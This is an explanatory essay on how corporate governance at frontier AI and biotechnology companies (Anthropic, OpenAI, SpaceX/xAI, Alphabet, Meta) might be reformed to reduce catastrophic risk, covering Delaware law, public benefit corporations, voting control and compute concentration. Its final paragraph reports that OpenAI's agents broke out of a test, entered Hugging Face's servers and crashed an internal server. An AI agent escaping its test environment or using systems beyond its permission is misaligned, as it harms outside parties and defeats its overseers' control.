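# Corporate governance reform at AI and biotechnology companies as a way to reduce catastrophic risk

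## What corporate governance is, and which companies are at issue

Corporate governance is the set of rules and bodies that determine who controls a company and for what purpose, and who can overrule its managers. Lawyers and economists have mostly studied how investors can stop managers from wasting their money. More recently, a smaller group of researchers has asked whether different rules at a few companies would lower the chance of a catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of very many deaths or lasting damage to civilisation.

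The companies at issue work on transformative technologies (ones that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did), specifically advanced AI and biotechnology. They are private in the sense that no state owns them, so they include publicly traded companies such as Alphabet as well as small start-ups. Corporations housed about half of all projects aiming at artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's), far more than any other type of institution, according to *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (2021), the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of a survey paper by Peter Cihon, Jonas Schuett and Seth Baum.

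### The chain of authority

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose law sets the standard governance structure. Shareholders elect a board of directors, which holds legal authority over the business. The board appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. The chief executive and the other officers run the company. They hire people, sign contracts and, at an AI company, usually decide which model to train and when to release it.

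By default, each group has power only over the next one down. Shareholders who think a product is dangerous cannot order the company to withdraw it. They can pass a resolution asking for its withdrawal, but the board is generally free to ignore resolutions on business matters like this. They can also replace the directors, and the new directors can order the withdrawal or appoint a chief executive who will.

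Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, shows how indirect control over a company's management can be. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees without a financial stake in the company, elects a majority of its directors. In *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, NDTV Profit found no power for the trustees to fire the chief executive in the prospectus that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. The trustees can remove and replace the directors they chose, but the board decides whether the chief executive, Dario Amodei, keeps his job.

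A company can also write itself an exception. SpaceX, the rocket company that absorbed Elon Musk's AI developer xAI in February 2026, has a striking one. Only a vote of its Class B shares can remove Musk as chief executive, as chairman or from the board, and Musk controls that class. Overseers of several investment funds pointed out in a letter, which Fortune (2026) reported, that he can therefore lose his position only by voting against himself. Lucian Bebchuk, who studies corporate governance at Harvard Law School, called the provision uncommon in remarks that appear in the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*. Usually, he said, the board decides whether to remove a chief executive, and a controlling shareholder relies on being able to replace the board. (SpaceX is a Texas corporation, so Delaware law does not apply to it, though the main links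 of the chain are the same.)

A young company's main shareholders tend to be a handful of investment firms. In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen (2025) explain that venture capital firms usually invest in exchange for preferred shares, which carry privileges that common shares lack, and insist on board seats. They often hold most of the votes as well. Through the board, they can hire and fire senior management, approve the budget and influence whether the company is sold. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all began as start-ups that needed very large investments, and Fan and Nguyen study them because each adopted a structure that departs from this arrangement.

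### Charter, bylaws, share classes and fiduciary duties

The charter, which Delaware calls the certificate of incorporation, is the company's founding legal document. It names the company's purpose, creates its classes of shares and fixes what each class may do. The board and then the shareholders must normally approve any change, so the charter is harder to change than the company's other rules and statements about itself. Changing it can still be fairly easy. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, xAI amended its charter in April 2023 to become a benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, and amended it again in May 2024 to stop being one. When a few people hold most of the votes, they can amend the charter without persuading anyone else.

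Bylaws rank below the charter and deal with procedure, such as how directors call a meeting, how many of them must attend, which committees exist, and where a shareholder may bring a claim. In most companies the board can amend them on its own. These procedures can matter to investors. SpaceX, for example, has a bylaw that sends shareholders' claims to arbitration instead of court, according to a June 2026 letter to the company that the Maryland Comptroller (2026) published. Under such a bylaw, an investor who objects to how the directors behave can still bring a claim, but can't have it heard in a public trial.

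Companies can use different classes of shares to separate voting power from financial stake. The simplest arrangement is one class with one vote per share. The same letter cites the Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other large shareholders, which treats "one share, one vote" as a bedrock principle. Many technology companies instead give their founders supervoting shares, which carry a larger share of the votes than of the company's value.

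Suppose ordinary shares carry one vote and founder shares carry ten, and a founder holds a fraction *x* of all the shares, all of them founder shares, while everyone else holds ordinary shares. The founder then has 10*x* / (10*x* + 1 − *x*) of the votes, which is more than half when *x* is more than 1/11. A little over 9% of the company is therefore enough to win any vote decided by simple majority. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), an early version of its prospectus, sets this ten-to-one ratio and also gives the ten-vote shares, voting alone, the right to elect a majority of the board.

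A class of shares can carry votes but no right to money. Anthropic's trust holds a class that pays no dividend and would receive nothing from a sale of the company, but lets the trust elect and remove directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company created this class by amending its charter at the close of an early funding round.

Fiduciary duties come from the law and bind directors personally. Directors must act with care, by staying informed and paying attention, and with loyalty, by not putting their own interests ahead of the company's. Delaware judges rarely second-guess an honest and informed decision, however badly it turns out, and most charters excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness alone. The duties therefore constrain self-dealing much more than poor judgement. With few exceptions, only shareholders can enforce them, by suing on the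 company's behalf. An outsider injured by the company's product cannot sue for breach of these duties, but may have a claim under another branch of law.

In an ordinary company, directors carry out these duties with the aim of earning a financial return for shareholders. The directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must balance that return against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are both PBCs.

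### Governance, regulation, safety policy and technical safety

Suppose a developer has just trained a model, and a test suggests the model could help a novice make a dangerous virus. Four things affect what happens next.

The test is technical work, and so is any retraining or filter that makes the model refuse such requests. The company may also have published a safety policy, a document committing it in advance to withhold a model with that test result until certain protections are in place. Regulation comes from the state, which may forbid the release by law or require a report to an agency, and penalize a company that disobeys. Corporate governance determines who in the company decides. Someone holds release authority, the right to decide whether a model is trained further, released to the public or withdrawn. Someone else may be able to overrule that person or rewrite the safety policy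 the week before the release, and someone can dismiss them both.

A company can be strong on one of these and weak on another. Excellent tests are of little use if the person who reads the results has no power to act on them, and a board with full formal power can still approve a bad release because the tests missed a problem.

The name of the 2018 "OpenAI Charter" adds to the confusion, because the document is a policy statement rather than a charter in the legal sense. In its best-known passage, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, another safety-conscious project in the late stages of the race to artificial general intelligence. The Charter may be sincere, but OpenAI can change it without the shareholder vote needed to amend a certificate of incorporation.

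The borders are not perfectly clean. California passed a law in 2025, SB 53, that obliges the largest developers to publish a safety framework and to follow it, which turns a voluntary document into something closer to regulation. Stock exchanges write rules about boards too. Nasdaq normally wants a majority of independent directors, but it exempts a "controlled company", one in which a single holder or group has more than half of the votes for directors. SpaceX claims that exemption because of Musk's votes. Anthropic has it because of the trust's, and has used it to seat its president Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on the board committee for nominations and governance, as reported in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

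Cihon, Schuett and Baum define corporate governance more broadly. They count nine kinds of actor in the corporate governance of AI, including workers, the media, competitors and governments, and list what each can do. Investors, for example, can complain to management, vote on resolutions, replace the board, sue or sell their shares. The broader definition is a reasonable way to map influence on a company, but the narrower one is more useful for asking about reform because it separates a company's rules from the people trying to change them.

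### Which organisations

The AI companies at issue are the frontier developers, which build the most capable general AI models of their time. The table below lists five American ones. Others include three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which the Future of Life Institute also grades and lists simply as for-profit companies.

The relevant biotechnology companies are more scattered, and few are well known. Makers of synthetic DNA receive a genetic sequence from a customer as a computer file, build the molecule and ship it to the customer. They include Twist Bioscience, which listed on Nasdaq in 2018, and Integrated DNA Technologies, which the conglomerate Danaher bought the same year. Their key decision is whether to fill a given order. Private laboratories, including those that run experiments under contract for other firms, decide which experiments to do and what containment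 to use.

Another group develops biological design software, which predicts how a protein will fold or proposes new proteins and stretches of genome. Many of these programs are now AI models. Their developers decide what to build and whether to let anyone download it. Some are companies, but the Arc Institute, which released the Evo models of DNA, is a nonprofit. Alphabet counts as both an AI company and a developer of biological design software, since Google DeepMind made AlphaFold, the best-known program for predicting protein structure.

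These firms have the same chain of authority as any other. At a subsidiary like Integrated DNA Technologies, the chain has one more link, because the only shareholder is a parent company with its own shareholders and board.

### The main AI developers in December 2026

| Developer | Legal form | Who elects the board | Do its shares trade on an exchange? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delaware PBC (OpenAI Group PBC) | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints and removes the directors | No. It has filed confidentially and expects to be ready in 2027 |
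| Anthropic | Delaware PBC | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority; the seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes for the other seats | Yes, on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary for-profit corporation | Alphabet's shareholders; Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold about half of the votes | Yes, Alphabet's (Google listed in 2004) |
| Meta | Ordinary for-profit corporation | Meta's shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes | Yes, since 2012 |
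| xAI | Part of SpaceX, a for-profit Texas corporation | SpaceX's shareholders; Elon Musk's ten-vote shares elect a majority, and his total votes decide the rest | Yes, SpaceX's, on Nasdaq since June 2026 |

Google DeepMind and xAI have no outside shareholders of their own, so the election that matters is the one for the parent company's board. Although the legal forms vary, in none of the table's five rows could ordinary investors count on choosing a majority of the directors, even if they all voted together. Alphabet comes closest to being an exception, because control there requires two people to vote the same way, and together they hold only about half of the votes.

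SpaceX priced its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the general public, at $135 a share on 11 June 2026, with trading due to begin the next day. Musk kept more than 80% of the votes, according to TPR's *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (2026). Anthropic followed on 19 November at $83 a share, and its shares closed 17% higher on the first day, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

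Reporters called SpaceX's IPO the largest in history, then said the same of Anthropic's. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) reports that Anthropic's $81.3 billion exceeded the $75 billion SpaceX first raised, but not SpaceX's total of $85.7 billion after its banks exercised an option to buy extra shares. Some outlets also called Anthropic the first frontier AI company to list. That is true only if one counts just companies whose main business is AI models, since Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX were already public.

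OpenAI's planned listing date has changed. In June 2026 the company announced that it had filed confidentially for an IPO, but warned that a listing might "be a while" because some of its plans were easier to carry out as a private company (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026, *OpenAI files for IPO*). In August its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told staff that it would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). By early November its president, Greg Brockman, said only that he expected the company to be ready for an IPO in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

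Listing on a stock exchange makes a company disclose more to outsiders, but it does not by itself change who elects the board, as SpaceX and Anthropic show. Before listing, a company must publish a prospectus setting out who holds which votes, and afterwards it must publish quarterly and annual accounts. Most of the detail about control of SpaceX and Anthropic comes from their prospectuses. OpenAI's filing is still confidential, so the public has no equivalent document.

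## The argument for acting on the companies' governance

The case for reforming these companies' governance has five premises:

1. A few companies' decisions carry a large share of the catastrophic risk.
2. Left to ordinary incentives, those companies take more risk than society would choose.
3. Governance changes what they decide.
4. People who care about the risk can change the governance.
5. Effort spent here does more than the same effort spent on the alternatives.

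The argument depends on all five premises. If premise 3 is false, for example, a company with a better charter will release the same models on the same dates. If only premise 5 is false, reform would still lower the risk, but the people working on it should work on something else.

Premises 3 to 5 need evidence about how boards, staff and investors behave in practice, which the following sections discuss. Premises 1 and 2 can be assessed largely with public data and some arithmetic.

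### Where the argument comes from

The survey paper by Cihon, Schuett and Baum provides much of the basis for this argument. They reject the view that a company's only aim should be to maximise profit, but do not otherwise define the "public interest". They use cases to illustrate the influence of nine kinds of actor. In 2018, Google left Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to classify drone video, after more than 3,000 employees signed a letter against it. That year, Microsoft employees also wrote to object to a defence contract, and Amazon employees to object to selling facial recognition to the police, but managers at both companies went ahead.

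Cases like these bear on premises 3 and 4, but they are too few to show how often pressure works. Cihon, Schuett and Baum say they did not analyse whether the actions they list are feasible or desirable. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary, they also did not try to evaluate how effective any particular intervention would be.

Baum and Schuett went further in a companion essay for people concerned with AI's effect on the very long-term future. They argued that these people should give corporate governance as much attention and investment as they give public policy, partly because it was neglected. When they searched the Effective Altruism Forum, where many of these people publish, they found six results for AI and corporate governance and 45 for AI and public policy. They also found no grant focused on corporate governance among those that Open Philanthropy, a large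 funder, had made to reduce risks from advanced AI. Neglect supports premise 5 because the first people to work on a problem can usually pick the easiest parts of it. The search is several years old, though, and prospectuses and newspapers now cover the control of AI companies extensively.

In a 2018 talk, Jade Leung, a researcher on AI governance, proposed that private AI labs should lead in governing the technology, at least at first. She said that states move slowly, lack technical expertise and have authority only within their borders, while the labs see what is coming and already operate worldwide. She also claimed that labs have, or can be given, good enough incentives to lead well. A few labs mattered far more than the rest, which made it easier to identify the people whose views counted.

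Leung therefore accepted premise 1 and partly disputed premise 2. She did not think companies were sufficient, since they can't pass laws and outsiders are often better at checking compliance. When an audience member worried that labs are not democratic, she admitted she had no solution if they went the wrong way. Governance reform is one attempt at a solution. One commenter thought she had made a straw man of regulation, because a modern regulator can let companies choose their own methods as long as they demonstrate safety.

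### An attempt to put numbers on it

The Effective Institutions Project, which looks for ways to improve how powerful institutions make decisions, published a ranking of institutions in 2022. Its researchers started with a list of 1,207, including companies, government agencies, universities and foundations. They checked which institutions had supplied the most members to 55 recent global commissions, and asked 92 experts to nominate the most powerful ones (30 replied). From this they picked 77 candidates and profiled 41.

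For each of the 41, they estimated how a well-designed philanthropic investment of $100 million would affect people's wellbeing over the next ten years and the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. An existential catastrophe is one from which humanity never recovers.

One reader worked through the second estimate for the US president's office, and the lead author, Ian David Moss, did not dispute the inputs. The investment would remove half of the existential risk that the researchers attributed to the office, but 40% of that improvement would have happened anyway. The result was a reduction of 0.135 percentage points, which implies that they had attributed 0.45 points to the office in the first place:

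0.45 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.135

The 0.45 corresponds to premise 1. The one-half is a single guess that covers premises 3 and 4 together, and much of the dispute over governance reform is about that number.

Amazon, DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI reached the top ten on both measures, as did the Executive Office of the US President and the National Security Council. The full text adds the Politburo of the Chinese Communist Party. Google also made the ten-year list, and Alphabet made the hundred-year list. The researchers did not single out any biotechnology company.

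They estimated total existential risk over the century at about 8%, and thought that work on all 41 institutions could reduce it by up to 1.2 percentage points. More than 70% of that reduction would come from the top ten. On these figures, spending about $1 billion on ten institutions would eliminate a tenth of all existential risk, which the same reader called "quite optimistic".

The researchers asked readers not to take the numbers literally and described them as something like an upper bound. The whole project took 250 to 300 hours, and they graded 24 of the 41 profiles "basic", meaning that the author had done desk research without special knowledge of the institution. They left out the risk that a clumsy campaign does harm. Their risk estimates came from a database in which AI ranked far above most other threats, so organisations involved in AI dominated the hundred-year ranking. If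 that database contained too many pessimists about AI, the ranking has the same bias.

Another reader objected to the finding that opportunities are concentrated in a few institutions. The reader argued that the researchers had modelled only institutions that they or their experts already considered powerful, so they could hardly have found the best opportunities elsewhere. Moss replied that his confidence in the finding was "moderately low" and that he regarded it as a working hypothesis.

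The list is also out of date. It describes OpenAI as having around 250 employees, and mentions Anthropic only as the company that some of OpenAI's safety researchers had left to form. A reformer who had spent the next four years on the four top-ranked companies would have missed Anthropic, now one of the leading developers. The list came with a warning that any of the young companies on it could fade or disappear.

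### How concentrated frontier development is

Premise 1 needs a measure of concentration. Counting projects is a poor measure because it gives a small start-up the same weight as Google DeepMind. Cihon, Schuett and Baum used research publications as evidence, writing that company researchers in the United States published more than academics, but the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute later corrected this to say that academics publish substantially more. Computing capacity, or compute, is more informative because developers need a great deal of it to train and run the most capable models.

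The table gives estimates from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI. They express each developer's computing power as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (millions of H100 equivalents) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
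| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

These central estimates add up to about 6.1 million. The world had between 12 and 16 million in operation at the time, depending on how long new chips take to install, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The five developers therefore used roughly 40% to 50% of the total, and Epoch AI concludes that they probably used less than half.

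Their share of the risk could easily be larger than that. Some of the remaining chips run recommendation systems for social media, which few people expect to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI and Anthropic were also growing faster than everyone else. Epoch AI gives an illustration in which the two start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple what they use every year while the world total triples. Their share of compute would then double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five.

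Ownership of AI compute is also concentrated, though among different companies. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, so the boards of a few cloud companies also have some say in what gets built. This may help explain Amazon's high place in the 2022 ranking.

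Open-weight models weaken this argument, because once a developer publishes a trained model for anyone to download, no board can withdraw it. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, the best open-weight model for cyber tasks in October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. If that gap holds and OpenAI's board refuses to release a model that is dangerously good at hacking, anyone will be able to download a similar one about half a year later, unless its developer also holds it back. Defenders could use the delay to fix vulnerable software.

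How much the companies' governance matters depends on the type of catastrophe. If the main danger is losing control of the most capable system, the few companies able to build it account for most of the risk. If the main danger is someone malicious using a good enough model, many more developers matter, and their number grows as compute gets cheaper. In *Effective Institutions Project's work on AI governance*, a page for donors, the charity Founders Pledge similarly expects leaked models and cheaper compute to increase the number of institutions that matter.

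Foreign developers, mainly Chinese ones, also weaken the premise, because reforms to American companies do not bind them. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, the writer Dror Poleg found that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models. Epoch AI reports that China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, but revenue is a bad guide to risk here because a developer may earn little from a model it gives away. The Effective Institutions Project expected people and organisations inside China to be better placed to improve institutions there.

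Premise 1 holds in a weaker form. Frontier AI development is still concentrated in a small number of companies, but the number that matter is closer to a dozen than five, and a reformer in the United States can influence only about half of them. These figures don't cover DNA makers or private laboratories, so the premise needs separate evidence for biotechnology.

### Why a company would take too much risk

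Premise 2 applies the standard economic idea of a negative externality, which is a harm from market activity that prices do not reflect. The people causing the harm therefore have no financial reason to avoid it. Cihon, Schuett and Baum give the example of competition to build more powerful AI systems, which can improve healthcare but also increases energy use and so adds to global warming.

Catastrophic risk is an extreme case. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion is considering a project that would add $20 billion to its value but has a 0.1% chance of causing $100 trillion of harm to other people, roughly the world's annual economic output.

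If the worst happens, the company can lose at most everything it has. Its expected loss is therefore no more than 0.1% of $1.5 trillion, or $1.5 billion, so it expects a net gain of at least $18.5 billion and goes ahead with the project. The expected harm to everyone else is 0.1% of $100 trillion, or $100 billion. Even if the company's $20 billion counts in full as a social benefit, the expected net loss to society is $80 billion.

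More generally, let *G* be the project's value to the company, *V* the company's total worth and *H* the harm to others. The company gains on average whenever the chance of disaster is below *G*/*V*, which is 1.3% here, but society gains only when it is below *G*/*H*, which is 0.02%. The company's limit is *H*/*V* (about 67) times society's, however much the project is worth. Smaller companies have even less reason for caution. A start-up worth $1 billion with the same opportunity would gain on average unless disaster were certain, because it could win twenty times what it could lose.

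The example leaves out what customers and others gain from the project. If the company captures only a fifth of the total benefit, the total is $100 billion and society breaks even. But most of that benefit would usually still come after a delay. If another year of testing would halve the risk, it would be worth $50 billion to everyone else but at most $750 million to the company. On financial grounds, the company will wait only if waiting costs it less than $750 million.

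The result also depends on the 0.1% figure, and nobody knows the true figure for a real model. A director who sincerely believes that the chance is 0.01%, which is below both limits, will see no conflict between the company's interest and society's. Some apparent greed may therefore be optimism, which a reform that only changes directors' incentives would not change.

### What might hold the company back anyway

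Several forces could make a company more careful than this. To change the decision in the example, they would have to add $18.5 billion to the company's expected loss.

Companies care about their reputation. Leung pointed to the backlash that Google, Amazon and Microsoft had recently faced from the public and their own employees over uses of AI, and argued that losing customers and staff hurts profits. She also expected companies to behave well to prevent costly regulation. But a catastrophe cannot cost a company more than it is worth, so the $1.5 billion already includes any loss from damage to its reputation. Reputation adds a further incentive only if customers leave because of the risk, before anything has gone wrong. To do that, they would have to notice a 0.1% chance of disaster that the company has every reason to keep quiet about. Leung conceded that public pressure sometimes fails,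 and that some companies care little and get away with it.

Liability has the same limit. A court could order the company to pay for all the harm it caused, but $1.5 trillion would cover only 1.5% of $100 trillion, assuming courts were still working. Liability works better when the carelessness that could cause a catastrophe also causes accidents small enough for the company to pay for. If the project also carried a 5% chance of a $400 billion accident, its expected damages would be $20 billion and the project would no longer be worthwhile.

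Insurance could raise the ceiling by adding an insurer's money to the company's. A fair premium for covering the whole harm would be about $100 billion, five times what the project is worth, so a company required to buy that policy would drop the project. But no insurer could honestly sell one. Even a policy with a premium just large enough to wipe out the $18.5 billion surplus would have to provide $18.5 trillion of cover, more than twelve times the company's value. A smaller policy might still help if the insurer insisted on inspecting the company's safety work.

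The staff's own fear of the outcome is a different kind of deterrent, because the people making the decision could lose their lives as well as their shares. Leung made a related point about companies, which "rely on the world existing" and on working markets. But each person bears only their own part of the harm. Suppose an executive owns 0.1% of the company and would pay $100,000 to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying. If a project with that risk adds $20 million to the value of her shares, fear for her own life will not stop her.

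She may also care about everyone else, and the arithmetic doesn't limit how much. This is the best reason to doubt premise 2, since many people at these companies say they joined because of the danger. Whether their concern changes a decision depends on who decides on releases and how large that person thinks the risk is. It also depends on the replacement effect, because someone who expects a competitor to take the same risk next month may see little point in refusing. Those who lose the argument can leave, as some of OpenAI's leading safety researchers did in 2020 and 2021. They founded Anthropic, which by the end of 2025 was using more compute than Meta's AI lab, according to Epoch AI's central estimates.

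## What a company's charter can require of its directors

Directors who care about people outside the company must still act within their fiduciary duties, and caution can cost shareholders billions. Delaware law gives directors more discretion to protect those people than is commonly thought. A company's charter can expand that discretion or, less often, oblige directors to use it.

### What an ordinary board may already do

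Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must try to maximise its long-term value for shareholders, and may consider anyone else's interests only as a means to that end. Judge Nathan Cook of Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears most disputes about fiduciary duties, restated this rule in July 2026 in *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P* (Cook 2026).

Two earlier decisions that Cook cites illustrate the limits. In 2010 the court struck down a takeover defence at Craigslist, the classified-advertising site, because its founders openly wanted to protect the site's culture rather than its value to shareholders. In 2024 it rejected an argument that would have greatly helped safety advocates. James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, argued that Meta's directors should count the harm the company does to the rest of the economy, because most shareholders have investments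 across the whole economy. The court answered that directors serve shareholders as owners of that one company.

The business judgment rule makes this duty loose in practice. When a shareholder sues over a decision, the court presumes that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and believed they were helping the company. The court considers whether the decision was wise only if the shareholder overcomes that presumption by showing a conflict of interest, bad faith or gross negligence. Delaware judges treat gross negligence as close to recklessness.

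An ordinary board can spend heavily on safety as long as it has a business reason, which is easy to find. A board that holds back a model for six months can point to the lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers that an accident would bring. The directors get into trouble mainly if they put on record that the delay will cost shareholders money and that they are doing it to benefit someone else.

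### When an ordinary board has to take the money

The duty constrains directors most when they sell control of the company. Shareholders who are bought out for cash won't benefit from the long-term rewards of caution, so those rewards can't justify a lower price. Under a doctrine named after a 1986 case about the cosmetics company Revlon, directors must seek the best price reasonably available, and judges review whether their efforts were reasonable. Cook quotes Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, as saying that a board in this position cannot consider which bidder would be the most responsible steward of the company's assets.

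In 2022, Elon Musk offered to buy Twitter for $54.20 a share, or about $44 billion. The board adopted a defence against the takeover, then accepted his offer ten days later. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, said in an Associated Press article that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought Musk the wrong person to police the public square. He explained that the offer was far above their advisers' estimate of the company's worth.

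Gadinis slightly overstates this, since a Delaware board can generally refuse to sell if it honestly believes the company is worth more on its own. But Twitter's directors would have had to base that belief on the company's financial value, not on fears about the quality of public debate. When Musk tried to back out that summer, the board sued to make him buy the company.

An ordinary AI developer that had decided to sell for cash would be in the same position. If a careful buyer offered $99 a share and a careless buyer offered $100, with equally certain financing, the board would have to accept the careless buyer's offer.

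### The statute on public benefit corporations

Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a PBC's charter must name at least one specific public benefit, which can be almost any good effect on people or causes other than the shareholders' own returns. The statute sets no weights or order of priority for balancing that benefit against shareholders' returns and the interests of the people the company affects.

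Delaware's public benefit corporation statute also protects directors. When they weigh shareholders' financial interests against other interests, their decision satisfies their duties to shareholders if they informed themselves, had no conflict of interest and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares does not by itself create a conflict, so a director with $1 billion of stock can still make a protected decision to release a risky model. If a director without a conflict fails to balance these interests properly, that failure does not count as disloyalty or bad faith unless the charter provides otherwise. A reformer could ask for such a provision, because Delaware companies can excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty.

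At least every two years, the company must tell its shareholders what public benefit objectives the board has set, how the board has chosen to measure progress, and how well the company has done. The company does not have to publish this statement or have it audited, but its charter or bylaws can require publication and certification by a third party.

As with other fiduciary duties, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. Those who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less.

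Before Anthropic listed, shareholders together needed 2% of its stock to sue, which was worth $30 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL reported before the offering. Now they need only $2 million of stock, or about 24,000 shares at the offer price, which one wealthy donor could buy. OpenAI has not listed, so a suit there still needs shareholders with 2%, or about $15 billion of stock. That estimate is based on the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake, which was worth close to $200 billion in September 2026 according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed the company's restructuring.

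A donor who sued Anthropic over a reckless release would still have to overcome the protection for directors. If she sued on the company's behalf, she would also need to have owned her shares when the board made the decision. Most shareholders who could sue invested for the financial return and are more likely to complain that a board was too careful.

A PBC can drop its status fairly easily. The Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019) required a two-thirds vote for an ordinary company to become a PBC, and Delaware had a matching rule for giving up the status. The state repealed both rules in 2020. A PBC can now drop the status like any other part of its charter, with the approval of the board and a majority of the voting shares.

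xAI, then a Nevada company, gave up its benefit corporation status in May 2024, and few people seem to have noticed. A year later, Fan and Nguyen were still studying it as one of the start-ups that had written public-good objectives into their governance.

OpenAI has less freedom to change the mission in its charter. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which set conditions for its restructuring, the company needs the OpenAI Foundation's written approval, and the Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees.

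### The first ruling

For thirteen years, no Delaware judge ruled on what duties PBC directors owe, or to whom. Etsy, the online marketplace, cited this legal uncertainty as one of its reasons for not converting to a PBC in 2017, according to CNA's *Explainer-What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* The first ruling came in *Drakes Landing*, a case about MPower Financing, which lends to international students.

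MPower was short of cash in early 2025. Two funds that had already lent it money offered more, on terms that would turn their old loans into shares at $2.25 each, compared with the $15.50 investors had paid in 2021. The funds' combined stake would rise from about 25% to nearly 85%. Holders of more than half the shares objected and asked for a vote, but a committee of three independent directors approved the deal without one.

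Cook dismissed the shareholders' suit. He held that PBC directors do not have to get the best price in a sale of control, because that would contradict their duty to balance interests. He left open whether judges should examine such a sale more closely than other decisions, but thought these shareholders would almost certainly have lost anyway. They had complained only about the price and the search for better offers. To show that the committee was uninformed, they would have had to allege that it had also failed to look into the other two interests. He equated a decision that no sensible person would approve with waste, where a company gets practically nothing for what it gives.

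A PBC board could rely on this ruling whether it sold to the careful buyer at $99, shelved a model worth billions, or released that model. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, conclude that an informed and disinterested board with a rational purpose should have "significant protection and flexibility". They are partners at Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that advised Anthropic on its share offering, but the court's opinion supports their reading.

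### What the purpose clauses commit the companies to

Each PBC writes its own statement of public benefit, so the wording could in principle require some things of directors that the statute does not. Anthropic promised in its 2021 charter to develop advanced AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", according to documents that Willison (2026) describes. The current version replaces those words with "the long term benefit of humanity". OpenAI's charter commits the company to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", including by conducting or funding research.

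Neither clause mentions safety or catastrophe. In Anthropic's, the word "responsibly" is the only restraint, and the stated benefit is the development of advanced AI. Directors who wanted to stop development permanently would find little support in the clause and would have to rely on the interests of the people affected. OpenAI's clause describes an outcome, so its directors could decide to let someone else build the technology.

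The mission statement on OpenAI's tax forms for 2022 and 2023 described AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The form for 2024, which OpenAI filed in late 2025, omits both "safely" and the part about financial return. A scholar of nonprofit governance, writing in The Conversation, called this a significant shift and argued that it would be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety if the mission did not mention it. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI has changed the statement six times in nine years of filings.

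The change is some evidence of the company's priorities, but directors' duties come from the charter, not from tax forms. Around the same time, OpenAI adopted a charter with a much more specific rule about safety.

### OpenAI's rule on safety decisions

By default, the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) do not have to put its mission first. *Not For Private Gain* raised this in 2025, when OpenAI proposed to move its business into a PBC. The agreement governing the existing company put the mission first, so the directors' duty would weaken unless the new charter changed the default.

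The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained a partial fix. On safety and security issues, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any ..." (Delaware News, 2025). Delaware law allows this because a charter can change how a board normally exercises its powers. The three-way balance still applies to other matters, such as pricing or a merger unrelated to safety.

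OpenAI has not publicly explained what it counts as a safety and security issue, as Not For Private Gain complained in September 2026. The group's main example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 27 June, staff who had linked suspicious activity to the test advised that stopping it "was not required". OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, three days after the agents crashed an internal server.

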